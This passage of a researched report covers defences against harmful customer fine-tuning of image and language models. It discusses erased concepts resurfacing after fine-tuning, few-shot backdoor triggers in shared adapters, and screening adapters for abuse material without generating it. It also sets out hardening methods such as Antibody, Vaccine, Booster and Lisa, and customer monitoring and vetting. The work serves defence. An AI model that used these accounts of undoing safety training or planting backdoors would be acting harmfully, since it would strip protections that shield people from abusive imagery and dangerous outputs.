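| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 31.7% | 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 40.3% | 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 84.0% | 87.2% |

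Fine-tuning on other people largely undid the removal of celebrities for five of the seven methods. With four of them, the fine-tuned model drew the removed celebrities more than 85% of the time. With the fifth, EraseDiff, the rate rose from zero to 69%.

UCE held up best. It edits the part of the model that links words to images, so that a celebrity's name leads to a generic person. When the researchers followed UCE with adapter training instead of training all the weights, the erased concepts did not return. But UCE barely removed unsafe content to begin with, so the small change in unsafe content after fine-tuning doesn't show that the method is robust. Erasing a name also can't stop a customer from using photographs to teach the model the same face again.

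After fine-tuning, models occasionally produced removed content unprompted. One model that could no longer draw cars but could still draw aeroplanes drew a car when prompted for an aeroplane. An honest customer could likewise get harmful images without requesting them.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified linear model, fine-tuning must bring back some of a removed concept if it pushes the weights even slightly in the directions that held the concept. Real image models are not linear, so the proof explains how the effect could arise but does not predict its size. In one experiment with MACE, 20 training steps on 250 pictures brought back removed celebrities. FLUX Pro's default was 300 steps, so personalisation jobs are probably not short enough to offer much protection. However, five pictures of a handbag may push the weights in fewer relevant directions than 250 pictures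 of faces.

*Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) likewise found that suppressed concepts can reappear after fine-tuning on harmless pictures, and warns companies that sell fine-tuning about this risk. It proposes keeping the safety changes in a separate adapter and combining it with the customer's adapter only when the model generates pictures, so that the customer's training can't overwrite them. A hosted service could do this for every customer, but someone running an openly available model could leave the safety adapter out.

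*Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) found that people can deliberately use light adapter training to restore concepts that developers had removed from Flux, an earlier generation of Black Forest Labs' models. None of these studies covers FLUX.2, whose developers also filtered nude and pornographic pictures out of the original training data. Filtering should be more reliable than suppressing learned concepts, because fine-tuning on harmless pictures can only bring back what the model once learned.

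### Openly available models and shared adapters

Most of the known misuse of people's likenesses has happened outside hosted training services. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with nearly 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four in five of these models were adapters. Some creators reported training on as few as 20 pictures, and one tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

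The researchers then hand-labelled a sample of popular Stable Diffusion and Flux variants from both websites. About 2,080 were made to depict identifiable people, and 96% of those depicted women. Not all of the people depicted were famous, and one person with a "Celebrity" model had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The researchers relied on names, tags and descriptions and generated no pictures, so their study can't show what people did with the adapters. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but the site prohibited explicit pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags. The researchers think their count covers only a small part of the total, since it leaves out adapters that people share privately.

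These numbers also affect estimates of the prior probability of misuse. The earlier text examples assumed that perhaps 1 customer in 1,000 was malicious. In the hand-labelled sample, 44.3% of the Flux adapters uploaded to Civitai in December 2024 depicted identifiable people. Many of their makers may have planned nothing sexual, and paying business customers are a different population from Civitai uploaders. Still, a provider that trains adapters on faces shouldn't assume that lack of consent is rare.

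The uploads were also concentrated. Of the 2,804 accounts that had shared a celebrity model, one had uploaded 975 such models. A platform can see this pattern in the account's history even when each set of pictures looks ordinary. Civitai also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model there designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors. This suggests that enforcement can work when a platform prioritises it.

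People who download adapters are also at risk. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, found that a few pictures, or even one, can train a model to produce unwanted output only when a trigger is present. It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Africa and colleagues collected 63,288 adapters from a large platform and found detailed training records for 13,224 of them. Only 22 of those had all the settings they associated with hidden triggers.

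### Checking an adapter without generating pictures

A company that receives an adapter instead of pictures has to infer what the pictures showed from the weights or from sample outputs. Sample outputs are not an option for child sexual abuse material. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, Boston University and the child-protection organisation Thorn, explains that even attempting to generate such material is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the tester's purpose.

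Africa and colleagues therefore read the adapter directly. In an idealised case, an adapter that teaches one subject changes a table of weights by

Δ*W* = γ*wa*ᵀ

Here *a* is the input pattern, such as a trigger word, that switches the subject on; *w* is what the adapter then adds to the model's computation; and γ is the strength. Singular value decomposition recovers the direction of *w* regardless of the trigger or the strength. The researchers collected these directions from several layers and trained a simple classifier on them, without running the image model.

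The apparent age of people in harmless pictures served as a stand-in for the illegal target. For 300 adapters trained on synthetic faces of adults, youths and children, the classifier distinguished the three groups with an average AUROC of 0.993. It did no better than chance at recovering the training settings, so it had presumably learned something about the subjects. The subject remained partly recoverable when hidden triggers were used.

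This is impressive for a method that needs no graphics processor, but recognising that an adapter was trained on children's faces is only half of the task. The classifier would also flag adapters trained on a parent's family portraits or a children's clothing brand's photos. Africa and colleagues did not test it on illegal adapters.

*Evaluation without Generation* included adapters specialised in illegal imagery, which the researchers accessed through authorised organisations. Their method runs the adapted model on random noise with no prompt, records the activations and stops before an image forms. For controlled tests, they trained 1,000 adapters on harmless images and 1,000 on adult pornography, varying the training settings. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that the method reliably detects both adult and illegal specialisation. Classifiers that used the raw weights sometimes scored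 higher, but the researchers traced this to differences in the weights that identified which image collection an adapter was trained on. Those differences wouldn't help to classify adapters trained on images from a new source.

The method looks for adapters trained directly on the prohibited content. It doesn't cover harm from combining adapters, one of which may simply reproduce a person's ordinary likeness. Black Forest Labs' beta allows only one adapter per request, which prevents such combinations on its own servers. The company's guide doesn't describe any screening of uploaded adapters, though the company may well do some.

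The number of adapters also makes screening difficult. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite a report that Civitai users trained hundreds of thousands of adapters in one month, so even a 1% false positive rate would produce thousands of false alarms. Reviewers would also need to know what each flagged adapter was for, and *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes that platforms still rely heavily on uploaders' descriptions for this.

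### Language models trained on image inputs

Customers can also fine-tune some language models on pictures to improve how well they understand images. OpenAI's *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024) reports improvements with as few as 100 pictures. The transport company Grab used 100 examples to teach GPT-4o to locate traffic signs and count lane dividers in street photographs. The fine-tuned model answers in text, so it can't produce fake photographs, but it could learn to identify strangers from their faces.

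OpenAI excludes certain kinds of pictures, so it doesn't have to judge the customer's purpose. According to *Vision fine-tuning*, OpenAI scans images before training and leaves out any that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. Microsoft also skips pictures with people, faces or CAPTCHAs. The rule works as well for ten pictures as for ten thousand, because the scanner only has to recognise what each picture contains.

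Such a simple rule also restricts honest customers. A hospital can't train on photographs that show patients' faces, even with the patients' written consent. The scanner also seems to make mistakes. In *Issue with Too Many Image Skipping During Vision-Fine-Tuning*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that 1,730 of 9,443 examples were skipped, although nearly all the pictures showed plants. Some may have been skipped because of broken links or invalid formats, which the error message also listed as possible reasons. In another thread, *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, someone who appears to work at OpenAI wishes for "better precision around which datasets were harmful vs not". They say the company skips pictures instead of blurring them because blurred pictures more often make a model perform poorly for reasons the customer can't see.

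An image-model provider could adopt the same exclusion and still serve customers who only want to train on products or styles. BurdaVerlag, for example, could still have trained a model on its cartoon pony. But the rule would end training on real people's likenesses, even for an actor or shop owner who uploads their own face. A provider that wants to keep those customers needs evidence of consent from outside the pictures.

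## What can a provider do when the data do not reveal intent?

Proof of consent is one kind of evidence from outside the uploaded data. A provider can also consider who the customer is, what the account has uploaded before and how the customer uses the fine-tuned model. It can make intent matter less by training its models so that harmful examples do little damage, whoever uploads them.

### Reducing the influence of harmful examples

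*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) combines two defences of this kind. The provider applies the first before offering the model to anyone and the second while training on a customer's file.

The first is extra safety training, using harmful requests that each come with a refusal and a compliant answer. Training on the refusals teaches the model to refuse, but later training can easily undo that. Antibody therefore also measures how quickly the model could learn the compliant answers:

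sharpness(θ) = L_harm(θ) − min L_harm(θ′), over all θ′ within a distance ρ of θ

Here θ is the model's current weights and L_harm is the loss on the compliant answers. Sharpness is high if a tiny change in the weights could make those answers much more probable. Training reduces sharpness, which leaves the weights in a region where L_harm is nearly flat. Gradients are small there, so a harmful example in a customer's file hardly moves the weights at first. The software also simulates a small step of harmful training and trains the model to refuse even after that step.

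Small changes can still add up over many updates. The second defence therefore gives each of the customer's examples a weight, which determines how much it contributes to an update. For a request *x* with answer *y*, the software compares the probability of that answer with the probability of a stock refusal:

score(*x*, *y*) = log [p(*y* | *x*) / p(refusal | *x*)]

weight = e^score / (sum of e^score over all examples in the batch)

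A model that is still safe assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, so harmful examples get low scores. Suppose a batch has two harmless examples with scores of 2 and 1, and a harmful one with a score of −3. Their weights are about 73%, 27% and 0.5%, whereas ordinary training would give each a third. The software recalculates the weights at every update.

In most of their tests, Nguyen and colleagues used files of 1,000 examples, 20% of them openly harmful, and trained adapters. A moderation model then judged each finished model's answers to 699 harmful requests. These are the results for Llama 2:

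| Customer's task | Harmful response rate, ordinary training | Harmful response rate, Antibody | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 36.3% | 1.5% | 92.7% | 93.6% |
| Sorting news | 34.6% | 1.2% | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| School mathematics | 23.9% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| General instructions | 39.5% | 24.2% | 61.4% | 58.1% |

On the first three tasks, the model became much safer and learned the task slightly better. Protection was far weaker on general instructions, the task closest to an ordinary chatbot. The researchers trained for 100 epochs on that task instead of 20, but this probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the rate stayed below 10% after 100 epochs on mathematics. The drop in the task score, from 61.4% to 58.1%, comes from a single run with 105 test questions and could be due to chance.

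The extra safety training took 5.8 hours instead of one, but a provider does it only once. Each customer's fine-tuning job took about 28 minutes instead of 16. Nguyen and colleagues consider the added time for each job a limitation, although it would be trivial for a ten-line dataset. A more serious limitation is that harmful response rates rose significantly once the learning rate reached ten times the researchers' usual setting. A provider that lets customers adjust the learning rate would have to cap it.

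### Files with no harmless examples

Nguyen and colleagues tested files that were up to 25% harmful. They did not measure harmful response rates for a file made up entirely of harmful examples, or for one whose examples only look harmless.

Judging by the formula, the weighting would fail on an entirely harmful file, because the weights in each batch always add up to 1. If three harmful examples in a batch have scores of −3, −4 and −5, their weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so together they keep all the influence. With one example per batch, which is presumably what Microsoft's automatic setting produces for a ten-line file, the weight is always 1 and the defence has no effect. A provider might fix this by adding trusted examples to every batch, but that would need testing.

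Scoring could mishandle harmless-looking examples in two ways. If the model would readily have given the customer's answer, the example gets a high score and full influence, even if it weakens refusals when combined with others. If the model would have refused, as with a clinic's reasonable questions about drug doses, the example gets a low score. That may protect the model, but it also prevents the clinic from teaching it to answer those questions.

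When a file does not reveal intent, the provider would have to rely mainly on the earlier safety training. When Nguyen and colleagues used only the flatness part of that training, without the weighting or the simulated harmful step, the harmful response rate on the mathematics task was 13.0%.

Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, did test an entirely harmful file. They combined two earlier defences, Vaccine and Booster, both of which harden the model before any customer uploads data. Each training step works as follows:

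1. Calculate the gradient *g* on a batch of harmful examples.
2. Move the weights a short distance in the direction that makes the harmful answers more probable, and calculate the gradient again, giving *g′*.
3. Restore the original weights.
4. On a batch of refusals, find the small shift in the model's activations that would most increase the loss, and apply it.
5. Calculate the gradient *s* for the refusals with the shifted activations.
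6. Update the weights using *s* + λ(*g* − *g′*).

Steps 1 to 3 come from Booster and steer the model towards weights from which a harmful update makes little progress. Steps 4 and 5 come from Vaccine and train the model to refuse even when its activations are disturbed, as they would be by harmful fine-tuning. Each training iteration takes about four times as much compute as in ordinary safety training, but customers' fine-tuning jobs take no more than before.

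Akram and colleagues then trained the hardened Llama 2 models for one epoch on 500 openly harmful examples and gave them ten harmful requests:

| Defence | Refusals before | Refusals after | Average moderation score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 100% | 20% | 0.315 |
| Vaccine only | 100% | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster only | 100% | 50% | 0.401 |

OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 40% of the answers from the model with the combined defence. When the researchers repeated that run, the model kept 40% of its refusals instead of 20%, so the ranking of the three defences means little. With only ten requests, a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24% to 76%. The study has no undefended model for comparison, and the researchers couldn't measure how much the defences impair useful learning because the file contained nothing useful to learn. They also counted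 any answer containing the word "illegal" or "harmful" as a refusal, so the models may have refused even less often than the rates in the table.

None of this is evidence that hardening can withstand an entirely harmful file. Akram and colleagues tested no harmless-looking examples, and neither study used a file as small as ten lines.

A model may withstand very small files somewhat more easily because they lead to fewer updates. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' comparisons, a model hardened with Booster responded harmfully 1.6% of the time after training on 500 examples and 44.5% of the time after training on 2,500 with the same proportion of harmful ones.

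Another defence in their experiments, Lisa, alternates between training on the customer's examples and training on safety examples, with a penalty for moving far from the earlier weights. It works without identifying which examples are harmful. Booster and Lisa together brought the average rate across three tasks to 1.8% for Llama 2 and 2.7% for Gemma 2, compared with 1.3% and 4.7% for Antibody. This combination looks more promising for a ten-line file than the weighting does. Guo and colleagues' success in restoring refusals with ten safety examples also supports this view, but nobody seems to have tried the combination on files this small.

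All these defences protect refusals. They would not stop a fraudster from training a model to write like a bank, or a stranger from training an image model on someone's portraits.

### Who the customer is

Verifying a customer's identity can change the prior probability of misuse, even though it doesn't reveal what the customer plans to do. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 verified customers is malicious, compared with 1 in 100 anonymous ones. If the audit by Egler and colleagues, set to a 1% false positive rate, raised a flag, the probability of malice would be about 0.6% for a verified customer and about 36% for an anonymous one.

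These shares are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. But verification probably discourages some people, because a provider that knows who they are can hold them responsible. It also lets the provider recognise someone who opens a new account after losing an old one.

OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks* refers life sciences customers to a special access programme if beneficial work requires a less restricted version of its services, and applicants must meet the company's criteria. A provider could similarly check once that a moderation team exists and does this work, instead of rejecting each file of abusive training data the team submits.

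A provider may know who owns an account without knowing who is using it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempted misuse of AI models has involved business customers' stolen credentials, which is difficult to detect without monitoring for abnormal behaviour.

### What the account has uploaded before

A ten-line file may be one of many from the same account. If a provider reviews ten such files together, it has a hundred lines to examine, and any change of subject between files may be informative. A customer who keeps submitting slightly altered files after failing the same safety test may be looking for a version that passes, although a clinic trying to repair its model would do the same. To tell the two apart, the provider would have to look at what changed between attempts.

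Comparing a customer's jobs over time requires keeping some record of them. According to OpenAI's guide to its data controls, the company stores uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs until someone deletes them, and normally keeps separate abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Microsoft logs only the verdict of its safety evaluations, which leaves less to compare. A provider could compromise by keeping test scores and a short description of each file's subject after deleting the file itself. It could then notice that a bookshop's third job was about locks, but it probably couldn't investigate why.

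None of this helps with first-time customers, who presumably submit many of the tiny datasets.

### Monitoring related requests together

The provider can gather evidence much faster once the model is in use. Suppose a monitor flags 1 in 1,000 requests from a typical honest customer and 1 in 50 from a malicious one. After 500 requests, the malicious customer would have about ten flags, while the honest one would usually have none or one. An honest moderation firm would be flagged more often than a typical honest customer because its work involves abusive text.

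To find patterns across requests, a provider has to keep the requests long enough to compare them. This conflicts with zero data retention, which many businesses want and which requires the provider to discard prompts and answers after processing them. Automated filters can then check each request only separately. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring customers with zero data retention to accept 30 days of storage to use its most capable models. Many customers in regulated industries found this difficult to accept.

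In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for signs of misuse across related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. In another version, OpenAI stores the content but the customer controls the encryption keys. When the systems detect a risk, OpenAI's staff learn only its category and severity, which they can use to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer can see the full alert and may share the content to appeal. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for human review.

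Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards work similarly. Customers can store their prompts and answers in their own cloud accounts, where automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons. When the system detects a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers, and the customer's security team investigates. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't read the conversations. The public beta began in November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

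OpenAI's system gives the company a limited signal that it can act on, whereas Anthropic's sends flags directly to the customer. Anthropic's arrangement suits a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password, but if the customer itself is malicious, the warning goes to the very party responsible for the misuse. Anthropic's filters for single requests could still stop some misuse, but its announcement doesn't explain what happens if a customer ignores the flags.

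### Do these systems cover fine-tuned models?

The companies' own pages don't establish that either system covers fine-tuned models. Neither announcement mentions fine-tuning.

OpenAI's guide to its data controls lists uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs as ineligible for zero data retention and for the version of Private Safety Processing in which OpenAI stores encrypted content. According to the guide, the same restrictions apply when the customer stores the content, so Private Safety Processing doesn't cover the upload or the training job. The usual channels for sending requests to a model are eligible, but the guide's table lists eligibility by channel rather than by model, so it doesn't show whether requests to a fine-tuned model are eligible.

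Anthropic's supported platforms include Amazon Bedrock, which also offers fine-tuning of Claude. The fine-tuned versions may not be covered, however, because Anthropic designed the safeguards for its most capable models and Bedrock may offer fine-tuning only for other models.

OpenAI keeps the training file and, by default, its ordinary abuse-monitoring logs, so it may have more evidence about a fine-tuning customer than about a customer with zero data retention. The lack of zero-retention coverage for fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to reduce safety, but it does reduce privacy, because a hospital can't fine-tune a model through OpenAI without leaving its examples on the company's servers until someone deletes them.

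### The costs of looking beyond the file

Limiting staff access to content protects privacy but makes mistakes harder to correct. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers help by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Its new system leaves this work to the customer, so a regulated firm must now staff the queue of alerts itself, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. The customer also pays for storing the logs.

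A large bank can do this, but a two-person company may not have a security team. Access is also limited to eligible organisations, and Anthropic's application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that completing the form does not guarantee a place. Those who don't qualify would have to accept ordinary data retention or do without some models. Identity checks create a similar problem for people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a journalist training a model to sort leaked documents.

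Checks before use also cause delay. Training on ten lines is so quick and cheap that even a day's wait for approval would make trying an idea much more burdensome. Monitoring avoids this delay but allows some harm to occur before anyone acts. In the invented example above, the malicious customer had already sent 500 requests.

OpenAI reduces this problem by responding in stages. According to OpenAI's safety guide, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 gets errors and a warning email. It loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. Developers can attach an anonymous identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI block one person instead of the whole organisation. The company can also delay an answer while it runs further checks. The warning and deadline give an honest customer time to respond, but OpenAI says it currently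 cannot reverse a block on an individual user.

A provider could apply a similar approach to fine-tuned models by limiting the number of requests at first and raising the limit as the customer's record grows. This is better suited to spam or fraud, where the harm depends on volume, than to weapons instructions, where ten answers could still do serious damage.

### What survives a download

Monitoring, account closures and output filters work only while the model runs on the provider's computers. If the provider lets customers download the weights, it can no longer observe what they do or withdraw the model.

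Hardening from the provider's own safety training remains in the weights, but anyone who downloads them can choose the learning rate and number of epochs for further training, and has no reason to use Antibody's weighting. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that safety training done in advance may not withstand many training steps or high learning rates.

Research from 2025 found that removing dangerous knowledge from a model's original training data can make it far more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. As with image models, fine-tuning can't draw out knowledge the model never learned, and ten lines can't teach it much. However, filtering might remove knowledge that honest scientists need, and it doesn't help with fraud, which requires little specialised knowledge.

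### Vetted customers or open access?

The main argument for restricting fine-tuning to vetted customers is that every other check can fail on a very small dataset. If one successful attack could contribute to many deaths, a provider can reasonably inconvenience thousands of honest customers to prevent it.

People who favour open access can point out that nearly all the inconvenience of vetting falls on honest customers. Suppose vetting stops half of malicious customers and causes 5% of honest ones to give up. If 1 customer in 1,000 is malicious, the provider loses about 100 honest customers for each malicious one it stops. The honest customers it loses would probably be mostly students, small firms and newcomers without a track record, while a well-funded criminal may be able to buy a respectable-looking company. Customers the provider turns away can also fine-tune an openly available model.

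Both arguments depend on how much more the hosted model can do than an openly available one. The case for vetting is strongest where that advantage is large, as it may be in biology or computer security.

They also depend on how common misuse is. If 1 customer in 10 were malicious and the invented rates of success and dropout stayed the same, the provider would lose about 0.9 honest customers for each malicious one it stopped. The rate of misuse may be closer to this among customers who train image models on real people's faces, although proof of consent would be more relevant there than a company registration.

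A single rule for all fine-tuning customers is therefore hard to justify. A provider could let anyone fine-tune its less capable text models, subject to safety tests and monitoring, and require vetting for its most capable models. If an unvetted customer's file raises concern, the provider could let the customer either explain the project to a reviewer or use the original model with written instructions, which leaves the model's safety training in place.
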